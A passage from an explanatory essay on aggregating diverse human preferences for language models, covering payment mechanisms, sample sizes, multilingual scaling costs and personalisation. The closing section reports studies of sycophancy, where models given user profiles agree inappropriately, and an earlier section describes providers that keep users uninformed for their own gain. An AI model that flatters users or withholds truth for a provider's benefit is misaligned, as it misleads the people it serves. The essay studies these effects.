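- **Voluntary contributions.** A majority could impose the project and its costs on everyone. Dearden notes that in a very large group this takes an extreme amount from the minority.
- **A balanced budget.** An outside funder could cover the shortfall, but Dearden notes that this is also extreme in a large group.
- **Independent values.** Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that a large group can reach the efficient decision if a shared unknown, such as how harmful a pollutant is, affects everyone's values. In the simplest version, people who report harm receive compensation only if everybody reports harm, so the payments would be enormous and very rare. Lehrer and Neeman find that bargaining still fails if people's views are correlated only with those of their neighbours and the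 rule treats everyone alike.

### Excluding people who don't pay

The most practical change is to exclude people who don't pay. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, studied goods such as cable TV and digital recordings, assuming that their cost grows in proportion to the population. In a large population, the good is almost certain to be provided if the best possible fee raises more per person than the good costs per person. A fixed fee is then nearly as good as any more complicated scheme. It is also strategyproof, because people only decide whether access is worth the price.

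Suppose people's values run evenly from 0 to 2 and the good costs 0.375 per person. A fee of 0.50 attracts three-quarters of the population and exactly covers the cost. The other quarter would have gained 0.25 each on average, so excluding them loses 10% of the possible net value. A profit-maximising company would charge 1 and exclude half the population, which loses 40%. These percentages stay the same as the population grows, whereas the loss approaches 100% if no one can be excluded. But no fee can raise more than 0.50 per person, so a good that costs 0.80 per person still goes unfunded even though its average value is 1.

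Norman doesn't discuss AI, but an AI subscription also excludes people who don't pay. Subscription fees can help pay for a model, but a developer learns little from them about how the model should behave, because someone who subscribes for help with programming may dislike the model's medical advice and still pay the same fee as someone who likes both. Excluding someone is a loss only if access is worth more to her than the cost of the computing needed to answer her questions.

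For a right to opt out to help, people who opt out have to give up the benefit. Konishi and Shinohara (2010) studied the case where people can refuse to contribute and still enjoy the good. They found that, under a wide class of rules, provision fell to zero as the population grew. If subscribers were paying to shape a model's behaviour, a free version with the same behaviour would tempt them to stop paying. Norman also points out that a benevolent provider would want to let everyone in once it had covered its costs, which would undermine the threat of exclusion.

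### Payment schemes for language models

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG payments to a service that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the groups' total value, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and charges each group the value the others lose because it takes part.

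Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its dislike of the answers it likes least. With payments, reporting honestly is always a group's best strategy if the provider knows the reports exactly. If each reward is off by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. The payment scheme works for rules that maximise total value, but it doesn't extend to max-min or proportional fairness, so a developer who wants either of those rules would need a different way to keep reports honest.

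The experiments used Meta's Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups. In one experiment, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than it gained. The results confirm the theory for these two simple lies, but they don't show how real organisations would behave.

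Computing the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, because the provider has to know what it would have trained without that group. Ten groups would need 11 runs, including the main one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main run adds almost no computation, but it no longer guarantees that groups report honestly. Stopping the extra runs early keeps that guarantee, but the provider may have to pay some groups.

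The payments may not cover the cost of this computing. In the earlier example, ten people rated how blunt a model should be; nine wanted 4 and one wanted 6. If each person's loss is the square of the distance between the model's setting and her ideal, the best setting is the average, 4.2, and the payments total 0.40. For 10,000 people with the same mix of views, the payments total 0.36, but the exact method needs 10,000 extra training runs if each person reports separately.

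*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, a mechanism that lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply without retraining the model. A model writes several candidate replies, and each advertiser scores them. MOSAIC picks one at random, favouring replies with high total scores and replies that a reference model, which represents the user's interests, would be likely to give. VCG payments guarantee honest scoring only if the system finds the best policy exactly, which is impractical here, so MOSAIC uses a different payment formula that guarantees it for any set of candidates.

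The tests of MOSAIC covered 50 queries, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random seeds. About 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the ideal result, using roughly as much computation as five ordinary queries. Each extra advertiser has to score all 20 candidates. This takes little computation for a few bidders, but if a billion users each scored the candidates, every reply would need 20 billion scores.

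Opting out doesn't fully protect an advertiser, because all advertisers share the same reply and it may favour a rival. Soumalias and colleagues show that no mechanism in this setting can guarantee that no participant loses, keep reports honest and approach the best result all at once. MOSAIC does guarantee that an advertiser who dislikes none of the candidate replies won't lose on average.

Both schemes require information about how much people value answers, but RLHF usually collects only choices. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies VCG payments for people who give only comparisons, but for dividing resources rather than training language models. Another option is to pay people for their feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay for honest subjective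 answers when nobody can check them directly. These could help with careless contractors, but a user who cares a lot about the model's behaviour might give up a small reward and answer dishonestly to influence it.

### Do payments give richer people more say?

VCG adds up dollars, so it maximises welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the third person in the opening example is poor, and a dollar matters ten times as much to her as to the other two. Losing $6 hurts her as much as losing $60 would hurt either of them, but A still wins. In the college-admissions example, the low-income students who most need to hear about Pell Grants could afford to bid the least.

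Payments shrink as the population grows, but the objection still applies because a report of $1,000 counts a thousand times as much as a report of $1, even if neither person pays.

Sun and colleagues put every group's reward model on the same scale, so a rich group can't simply report that its favourite answer is worth more. But their proof assumes that money is worth the same to every group. A group so rich that the payment hardly matters to it can gain by overstating its size.

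A developer could instead give poorer people's reports more weight. With a weight of ten, the third person gets B and pays $0.90, which is the others' $9 loss divided by her weight. People still do best by reporting honestly on A and B, but if the weights depend on reported income, they have a reason to understate their income. Equal budgets of credits would separate influence from wealth more directly, but credits deter exaggeration only if people have something else worth spending them on, such as other questions about how the model should behave.

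The objection is weak when the participants are departments of one company, because all the money comes from the same organisation. It is much stronger for a public chatbot, and strongest when advertisers pay to change what the chatbot tells people. In MOSAIC, the user reports nothing, and the platform decides how much weight the reference model's answers get relative to the advertisers' bids.

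## How much more data and computing do extra groups and languages need?

Every rule discussed so far depends on people's reports, but a developer doesn't need more reports just because a model has more users. Suppose a developer wants to know how much users value an answer on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks n people chosen at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the chance of missing the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance to 5% gives

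n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

which is about 18,400 people for ε = 0.01. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is the same for a million users and for eight billion.

The required accuracy and the amount of disagreement affect the number of people needed much more. Halving the error takes four times as many people, so about 740 are enough for ε = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any pattern of opinion, so it tends to give a higher number than necessary. For ε = 0.01, the approximation that pollsters use gives 9,600 people if half the users value the answer at 1 and half at 0, and about 1,500 if users' values have a standard deviation of 0.2.

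Small groups are harder to measure. A random sample of 18,400 people includes about 18 members of a group that makes up 0.1% of users, so it can estimate that group's average only to within 0.32. To reach 18,400 members, the developer would have to randomly sample about 18.4 million people. If the developer can seek out members of the group, it needs to sample only 18,400 people.

Population growth can therefore make a minority harder to find. A group of 100,000 people is 1% of ten million users but only 0.01% of a billion. To include 18,400 members of the group, a random sample would need 1.84 million people in the first case and 184 million in the second. Recruiting members directly takes 18,400 people in both cases, but the developer has to know who belongs to the group. Speakers of a language are easy to identify, while people who share an unusual moral view are much harder.

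Seeking people out saves less when there are many small groups to measure. The table shows how many people a developer needs to be 95% confident that every group's estimate is within 0.01, if each person belongs to one group:

| Groups | People per group | Total people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 41,500 | 4.1 million |
| 1,000 | 53,000 | 53 million |

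The total data needed grows slightly faster than the number of groups, G, because more estimates mean more chances for one of them to be wrong. Overlap between groups reduces the total, since a Catholic nurse who speaks Spanish can count towards three groups.

All of this assumes random sampling. If a fifth of users never answer surveys, and their average differs from everyone else's by 0.3, the estimate will be off by 0.06 no matter how many people the developer asks.

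### Learning one model for many groups

A model also has to answer prompts that nobody rated. Multi-distribution learning studies how much data it takes to train one shared model whose error on its worst-served group is as low as possible. This is max-min fairness, with low error standing in for high value. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that the total number of samples needed is of order

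(d + G) / ε²

leaving out logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate models are. It is the largest number of examples that they can sort into two classes in every possible way.

One group alone needs about d/ε² samples, and each extra group adds only about 1/ε², roughly the number needed to estimate one more average. If d is 10,000, going from one group to 100 raises the total by about 1%. A developer who instead decides in advance to collect the same amount of data from each of G groups may need on the order of dG/ε² samples, or 100 times as many for 100 groups as for one.

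Zhang, Zhan and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks the best model for the current mix of groups, and the adversary then gives more weight to the groups for which that model performs worst. The developer collects more data from those groups and reuses data from earlier rounds. This requires little data because data from any group helps narrow down the shared model, so most groups need only enough to show whether the model performs badly for them.

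The saving depends on choosing at random among several trained models, which for a chatbot could mean keeping several models and drawing one for each request. In some cases, a developer who must pick one fixed model from the original candidates again needs on the order of dG/ε² samples.

Keeping the total data near (d + G)/ε² also depends on collecting it in stages. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) showed in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that about √G rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is roughly 10 rounds for 100 groups and 100 rounds for 10,000. Fewer rounds can work if some candidate model serves every group without error. In that case, the data needed with r rounds is the amount needed for one group multiplied by G raised to a power of order 1/r. If the power were exactly 1/r, 100 groups would need 100 times as much data as one group with one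 round, 10 times with two and about three times with four.

In the experiment with maths solutions described earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar benefit from sharing when the minority supplied little data. But more data can't settle a real conflict between groups. The theory guarantees only a worst-group result close to the best that any candidate model could achieve. It also assumes that the developer can measure the error on each example, but choices between answers don't show how much people care.

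### Is representing everyone exponentially expensive?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Position*. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative, robust and computationally tractable at once. They state that, for a global population, representing people to within 0.01 while failing in fewer than 0.1% of disturbances takes on the order of 2^c operations, where c is the number of dimensions of context. They also estimate that true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 used in current practice.

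Their definition of representativeness doesn't support these figures. It requires only that the reward model's estimate of a policy's average value be within ε of the true average. A random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to check this for one policy at ε = 0.01. A policy that everyone hates, or one that gives a minority nothing, would pass if the reward model estimated its average value accurately.

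The definition of robustness is also easier to satisfy than the claim suggests. Disturbances, such as corrupted data or a change in the kinds of prompts, are drawn at random, and the policy's average value must stay above some minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001 and a policy passes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. Each test may need ratings from many people, but the number of tests doesn't depend on c or on the population. Finding a policy that passes could still be hard, but Sahoo and colleagues don't prove that it takes 2^c operations.

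Someone who wants blunt advice about a sprained ankle probably wants it about a sprained wrist too, so a developer shouldn't have to learn separately what people want in every possible context. If it did, the amount to learn would grow exponentially with the number of features, and 50 yes-or-no features would give about 10^15 contexts. If a person's value for an answer is instead a weighted sum of 50 features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method, the developer has 50 weights to learn.

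The paper's formulas are also inconsistent about population. One has the population, n, in the denominator, so the required number of operations would fall as the population grew. Another makes the number of samples proportional to the population. Sahoo and colleagues describe their results as "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed. The low end of their range of 10^16 to 10^51 operations is well within practical limits, since training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, takes about 5 × 10^22 operations.

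The range of 10 million to 100 million samples is more plausible, though Sahoo and colleagues don't derive it. In the table above, measuring 1,000 groups to within 0.01 requires 53 million people. The total is this high because many small groups are each measured separately, and it would be the same if each group were ten times larger.

Their complaint about who supplies the data is stronger. They describe a typical pool of about 1,000 annotators, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Developers often choose these annotators because they tend to agree. Recruiting more people like them would make the developer more confident in a biased estimate. Sahoo and colleagues suggest asking people mainly about the questions on which the model is uncertain, which is similar to what the adaptive methods above do with groups.

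### Why agreement asks for more than good service

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much n participants, both people and AI systems, must communicate to agree about M tasks. Each task has an objective, such as honesty or privacy, that takes a value between 0 and 1 in each possible state of the world. Participants start with different information and beliefs. They agree when, with high probability, any two participants' expected values for every objective differ by at most ε.

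Nayebi's lower bound states that in the worst case this takes on the order of

M × n² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if all participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For one task and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 6.6 million bits for 1,000 people. For a billion people it is 6.6 × 10^18, or about 0.8 gigabytes each.

A model can serve people well without making them agree in this sense. Someone asking about a rash doesn't need to have the same estimate of the model's honesty as every other user. The developer needs to know what people want, but could learn this by collecting an 8-bit rating from each of 18,400 random people, which is about 150,000 bits in total whatever the population. Agreement also doesn't guarantee good service, because everyone could agree precisely about how a model behaves while a minority still disliked it.

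The n² also looks too high for agreement itself. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds up a communication requirement for every pair of participants in its proof, but one message can help many pairs at once. In the proof's example, each participant holds a private number and the group has to learn the sum. Everyone could send their number to a central hub, which would then send everyone the total. For 1,000 people this takes about 2,000 messages, while there are nearly 500,000 pairs. The number of messages grows in proportion to n, so the example doesn't seem to show that every possible procedure needs communication that grows with n².

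Nayebi also gives a procedure that is certain to reach agreement, but the upper bound on the resources it needs includes a term that grows with n⁷. For 1,000 people, n² is a million and n⁷ is 10^21, so these bounds are a poor guide to the resources needed in practice.

The growth with M is harder to avoid. If 1,000 questions are unrelated, the developer needs answers to all 1,000, even from a fixed sample of people. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small list of values for AI systems. That would save data here too, though it would leave out any values not on the list.

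### How much computing does another language take?

New languages need more data and computing for a different reason. Two groups that speak the same language can share nearly all of what a model knows, but a new language brings its own words and grammar, which the model has to learn before it can account for the speakers' preferences. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) point out in *ATLAS*, a summary of their work for Google, that public research on how training needs grow has mostly studied English.

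The full study, by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The text came from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. For a model trained on L languages, with equal amounts of text from each, they fitted

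loss = E + A × L^0.11 / P^α + B × L^(−0.04) / T^β

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens per language. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are other fitted constants.

The first fraction is the part of the loss caused by the model's limited capacity. It rises by 16% if the number of languages quadruples while P and T stay fixed. The second is the part caused by limited text, and it falls by about 5% because training on one language helps the model with others. Overall, the model usually becomes slightly worse in each language, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

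A developer can prevent this loss by training a larger model on more text. Longpre and colleagues calculate that the cheapest way to do so multiplies training computing by r^0.97 when the number of languages grows r-fold. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, reports the multipliers for twice as many languages, and the tenfold row follows from the same formula:

| Languages | Parameters | Total training text | Training computing |
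|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times | 9.3 times |

When the number of languages quadruples, each language needs 32% less text, but the model must be larger, which offsets most of the saving in computing. Training one shared model takes 3.8 times the original computing, compared with 4 times for four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages.

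The larger model also needs more computing for every reply. If a model uses all its parameters for each token, a reply of the same length takes 1.4 times as much computing, even for someone who writes only in English. Suppose the original model had 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, and a typical reply is 500 tokens. After about 43 billion replies, the extra computing for replies would exceed the extra computing for training. A billion people who each received six replies a day would reach that point in about a week. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which can make the increase smaller.

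None of these data and computing needs depends directly on the number of users, n. Once a model handles Hindi well, another hundred million Hindi speakers require more replies but no more training. Under equal sampling, a language with a million speakers takes as much training as one with a hundred million. So if a developer starts with the most widely spoken languages, the training needed per new user rises as the developer adds smaller ones.

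The formula comes from training runs with one or two languages and runs with 4 to 50, all on models far smaller than today's largest. Longpre and colleagues found that extra languages reduce performance less in larger models, so extrapolating to a much larger model is uncertain. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, argues that limited capacity only partly explains the drop in performance. It also points out that many languages don't have a supply of good text to add to the training data. Loss also doesn't measure how well a model serves its users. A model could predict Hindi text as well as English text and still give Hindi speakers advice they don't want.

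### Which languages help each other?

The cost of adding a language to a model also depends on which languages are already in its training data. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on two, and estimated the effect of each of 38 languages on the others. A score of 0 means the second language has no effect on the model's progress in the first, and a negative score means it slows that progress. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

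These comparisons held the model's size fixed, so they include the loss from limited capacity. Some pairs did much better than average. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto, which have much less text, interfered significantly with every other language in the test.

English speakers seem to benefit less from a shared model than others do, since multilingual training required the most extra computing for English. A developer who cared only about existing English-speaking users would therefore add fewer languages than one who cared about everyone's welfare.

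### When is it worth training a model for one language?

A developer who wants a model for a single language can train it from scratch or fine-tune an existing multilingual model, which means continuing its training on text in that language. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches using models with 2 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer training on fewer tokens than that does better to fine-tune, provided that someone else has already paid to train the multilingual model.

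Many languages don't have enough text to reach the crossover without heavy repetition. MADLAD-400 has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, so training on 144 billion tokens would take about 18 passes through it. Swahili would take 187 passes. Longpre and colleagues found that repeated text becomes less and less useful. This limits what a national model trained from scratch could gain, unless its developer can find text that isn't on the public web.

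The researchers also fitted a separate formula for each of six languages. The last column below applies those formulas to models trained on one language, with a single pass through all the available text. It shows how much of the loss comes from having limited text:

| Language | Tokens in MADLAD-400 | Compared with English | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 100% | 0.03 |
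| Russian | 705 billion | 25% | 0.02 |
| French | 363 billion | 13% | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.28% | 0.42 |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 0.03% | 1.2 |

The Swahili figure is rough because the fit set that language's unavoidable loss to zero, which may have overstated how much of the loss comes from missing text. Text can be scarce even for large groups of users. India has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, but the collection has about 350 times as much English as Hindi. Some Indian users write in English, perhaps partly because models handle it well.

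The way a model divides text into tokens can make some languages more expensive to use than others. The multilingual models in ATLAS had one vocabulary of 64,000 tokens for all their languages, so they split words into more pieces in languages with few tokens of their own. Businesses that build on AI models usually pay by the token. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens in Hindi as in English, it costs twice as much in Hindi at the same price per token, and a long Hindi conversation reaches the model's length limit sooner. A larger vocabulary could narrow this gap, but it would add parameters.

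Collecting text for the worst-served languages may be much cheaper than enlarging the whole model. According to the fitted formulas, doubling the Swahili text would take another 0.77 billion tokens and lower the loss on Swahili by about 0.2, while doubling the English text would take another 2.8 trillion tokens and lower the loss on English by less than 0.01.

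## How much of the loss can personalised models recover?

In the earlier example with two types of user, a single policy achieved a welfare of 0.5, while one matched to each user's type achieved 1. If the model predicts the type correctly 75% of the time, welfare is 0.75, so it recovers half of the loss. The gain from personalisation therefore depends on how well the developer's information about a user, such as her group memberships or past choices, predicts what she wants.

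### One policy for overlapping groups

If no one belongs to more than one group, a developer can run Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) separately for each group. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three groups, which may want different answers, and the model can give her only one. The developer could treat every combination of memberships as a separate group, but G groups can form up to 2^G combinations. Thirty groups could form about 1.07 billion, nearly one for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so most combinations would have hardly any data.

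Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which trains one policy for all the groups. It works on one prompt with m candidate answers. For each group, it keeps a weight and a set of probabilities for giving each answer. Training then repeats four steps:

1. A new user arrives, and the algorithm looks up her groups.
2. It takes a weighted average of those groups' probabilities, which is its current policy for her.
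3. It draws one answer from that policy and another at random from the rest, and she chooses between them.
4. It updates all of her groups. Each group's probabilities shift towards the answer she chose, and a group gains weight if its probabilities suited her choice better than the average did.

Each person gives only one comparison. The final policy averages the policies from every round, so the model can serve a new user as soon as her groups are known.

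With high probability, the guarantee holds for every group at once, so no fixed mix of answers would beat the policy by more than a small margin when any group's members compare the two. It follows from the tangent-and-chord argument for NLHF that, with β = 4.6 and enough data, each group gets at least 43% of the welfare it would get from the best policy for that group alone.

The number of people who must give comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 roughly doubles the requirement if the smallest share stays the same. Cutting that share from 10% to 0.1% multiplies it by 100. Both increases apply if the groups don't overlap, because the smallest of 1,000 separate groups can contain at most 0.1% of users, whereas overlapping groups can be both numerous and large.

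A welfare guarantee for each group doesn't ensure the same level of welfare for the whole population. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all want the same answer. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives the right answer only to the second kind achieves half the possible welfare in each group but only a third overall, because the well-served users count in both groups. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the guarantee to the whole population.

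### What the groups must reveal

Personalising by group doesn't improve the worst case if the groups are unrelated to users' preferences. Giving the groups different answers then has the same average effect as giving everyone a random mix of those answers.

At the other extreme, if a group's members share a favourite answer, the loss within that group approaches zero as data accumulates. In the earlier example, 18.7% of people value only answer a, at 1, and the rest value each of the other answers at 0.1, so pooled comparisons all split evenly. If some observable trait separates the two kinds of people, each group's preferences can be learned from its own comparisons, and welfare can reach 0.268, compared with 0.187 for the best single policy.

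Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people over 45, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas with different ages, education, technical backgrounds and tastes in writing. The algorithms saw one simulated comparison per person and never saw the ratings. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, relative to the best fixed mix for that group:

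| Method | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 93% of its benchmark welfare from GLHF and 78% from NLHF. Picking a coffee at random, with equal chances for each, also served that group better than NLHF, because learning from everyone's choices had moved NLHF's single policy away from what some groups liked. Averaged over the population, GLHF's welfare was only about 1% higher than NLHF's, so knowing the groups mostly helped the people that policy served badly.

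The design of these studies somewhat favours personalisation. Brodkey and colleagues used a reserved sample to choose the groups, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. In the blue-sky study, the groups were defined by traits that the researchers had written into the personas, so membership was almost certain to predict the ratings.

The theory also explains little of the success. In the main tests, choices always followed the ratings, which makes the worst-case distortion infinite. GLHF still did better in the coffee study when choices were noisier (β = 4), at 1.09 against 1.27 for NLHF. But with only about 3,000 people in training, the formula's margin exceeds the largest possible one, so it provides no guarantee.

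### Learning one person's tastes

Two women of the same age and profession may still want different answers. A developer could train a separate reward model for each person, but most people will never supply enough comparisons. Several methods from 2025 instead assume that everyone's tastes combine the same few ingredients:

value to a person = w₁f₁(answer) + w₂f₂(answer) + … + w_J f_J(answer)

The functions f₁ to f_J score features of an answer, such as its formality, and are trained partly on many people's choices. A new user has to reveal only her J weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that using more than about six functions brought little further improvement. Six four-byte weights for each of a billion users would take 24 gigabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle.

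The method needs 10 to 20 comparisons from each new user. Each question presents the pair of answers for which the method's prediction is most uncertain, and 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. In a test with 28 volunteers, the method learned from each person's first 15 choices. In the next 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The test didn't include a model tuned to the volunteers' average taste, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

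Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reported large gains from even less data. On the PRISM conversations they had only about four comparisons per person, yet their method predicted people's choices much better than a shared reward model did. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) later repeated the test and found that this method, called LoRe, did slightly worse than a shared model. It also introduced a method of its own, which learns starting weights that can adapt to a new person after a few examples. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, on PRISM and on a set of Reddit summaries with far more comparisons per person:

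| Data | Tested by | Shared model | LoRe | *One Adapts to Any*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 71.0 | |
| PRISM | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.4 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| Reddit summaries | Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 65.6 | |
| Reddit summaries | *One Adapts to Any* | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.6 |

Both teams filtered PRISM in the same way and split its users in half, so it is unclear why their results differ so much. Until someone resolves this, a gain of one or two percentage points seems a safer estimate than eight. Small gains can still matter, because noise in people's choices limits how accurate any method can be. If someone picks the answer she prefers 73% of the time, even perfect knowledge of her values would predict only 73% of her choices.

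The method in *One Adapts to Any* correctly predicted only about 38% of choices for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. This could be mostly due to chance rather than a failure to serve unusual people. If the method were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

Other tests also suggest that individual tastes are hard to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict how people would rate personalised answers, and the predictions correlated at only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. Trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so the user herself may be the only good judge.

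A larger population can make individual tastes easier to learn if it is also more varied. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a model that keeps learning from its users' choices, assuming that each person has a clear favourite answer. If the weights users give to shared features vary enough to reveal every feature that could change someone's best answer, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the model runs. Otherwise, for a natural class of learning methods, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. Adding people with the same tastes as existing users doesn't provide this variety.

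The number of comparisons each user makes doesn't rise with the population. A billion users would make 15 billion comparisons in total, but each would make only 15 and would benefit from their own answers.

### Do people still have a reason to lie?

If what a person reports about herself affects only the answers she gets, she does best by telling the truth. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. In one of their models, a provider opens the conversation by asking who the user is, then follows the policy that is best for that type of user. No user gains by claiming to be a different type, because the policy for her true type is already the best available to her.

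People again have a reason to lie when they share data. Each comparison in GLHF changes the probabilities for every group its author belongs to, and Brodkey and colleagues don't analyse whether people could exploit this. Smaller groups also give each person more influence. If a model's bluntness follows the average report, someone who exaggerates by 4 points moves the average by 0.000004 among a million people and by 0.004 among 1,000. Grouping users encourages honesty if it puts people who agree together, but it can encourage lying if the groups are small and their members still disagree.

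Individual reward models share data too, since everyone's choices help train the common functions. One person among millions has almost no effect on these functions, but an organised campaign could have a noticeable one.

People may also care what the model tells others, for example about vaccines. They have no reason to lie if their reports affect only the answers they get themselves, because lying wouldn't change what others are told. But if the data are shared, they can exaggerate their views to change the answers their group receives.

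### Personalisation when providers compete

The developer discussed so far wants to serve its users well. Collina and colleagues study AI providers with aims of their own, such as a drug company whose medical chatbot favours its products. Each provider commits to a policy, and each user then picks the provider that helps her make the best decisions.

With personalisation, competition can make these providers serve everyone well. Collina and colleagues assume that a provider's interests split into separate parts for separate users, and that each user's interests are approximately a positive combination of what the providers want from her. Under these assumptions, if a user were getting poor advice, at least one provider could gain by offering her better advice without changing what it tells anyone else. So when no provider can gain by changing its policy alone, every user does about as well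 as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

This can fail if each provider must treat all users alike, as with a downloadable model that anyone can run. Suppose there are two providers and two users. The first provider gains 0.25 if the first user learns the truth and 0.75 if the second user remains uninformed. The second provider has the same gains with the users swapped. Each provider earns 0.25 by telling everyone the truth and 0.75 by saying nothing useful, so neither user learns anything.

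In this setting, a new user can also make things worse for existing ones. Collina and colleagues give an example with a single provider and a user who must identify which of two equally likely situations she is in. She gets 1 for a correct answer and 2/3 for declining to answer. The provider also prefers her to be correct, so it tells her the truth. Then a second user arrives, whom the provider wants to keep uninformed:

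| What the provider does | Provider's payoff | First user's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Informs both users | 1/4 | 1 |
| Informs neither | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Informs only the first | 3/4 | 1 |

The third option requires personalisation. Without it, the provider informs neither user, and the first user loses a third of her welfare because someone else joined. With it, existing users keep their guarantees whoever joins, though the newcomer has none.

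Collina and colleagues tested their assumptions on opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Positive combinations of the models' answers matched each group's answers fairly well, and the match improved with more models. But these models weren't competing, and survey answers only roughly represent a company's interests.

The result also assumes that users can tell which provider leads them to better decisions. If people instead choose the chatbot whose answers they find most pleasant, competition may favour providers that flatter their users.

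### Flattery

A model that knows what a user believes can agree with her even when she is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement from particular fictional users. They counted agreement as a fault only when the message called for correction or caution. Placing the matching user's profile just before her message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

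In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from real conversations that 38 American students had over two weeks. They measured how often the advice avoided finding fault with the user. A memory profile increased this avoidance by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, so personalisation doesn't seem to make flattery unavoidable. Newer models may behave differently.

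Training on a user's choices could add to the problem if people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, but the pattern varied. When a user had made an unjustified moral claim, people chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often in Chatbot Arena, where they vote on answers to their own questions, but 2 points less often in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in many ways, but a model that learns from people's everyday choices would learn under conditions more like Chatbot Arena's.

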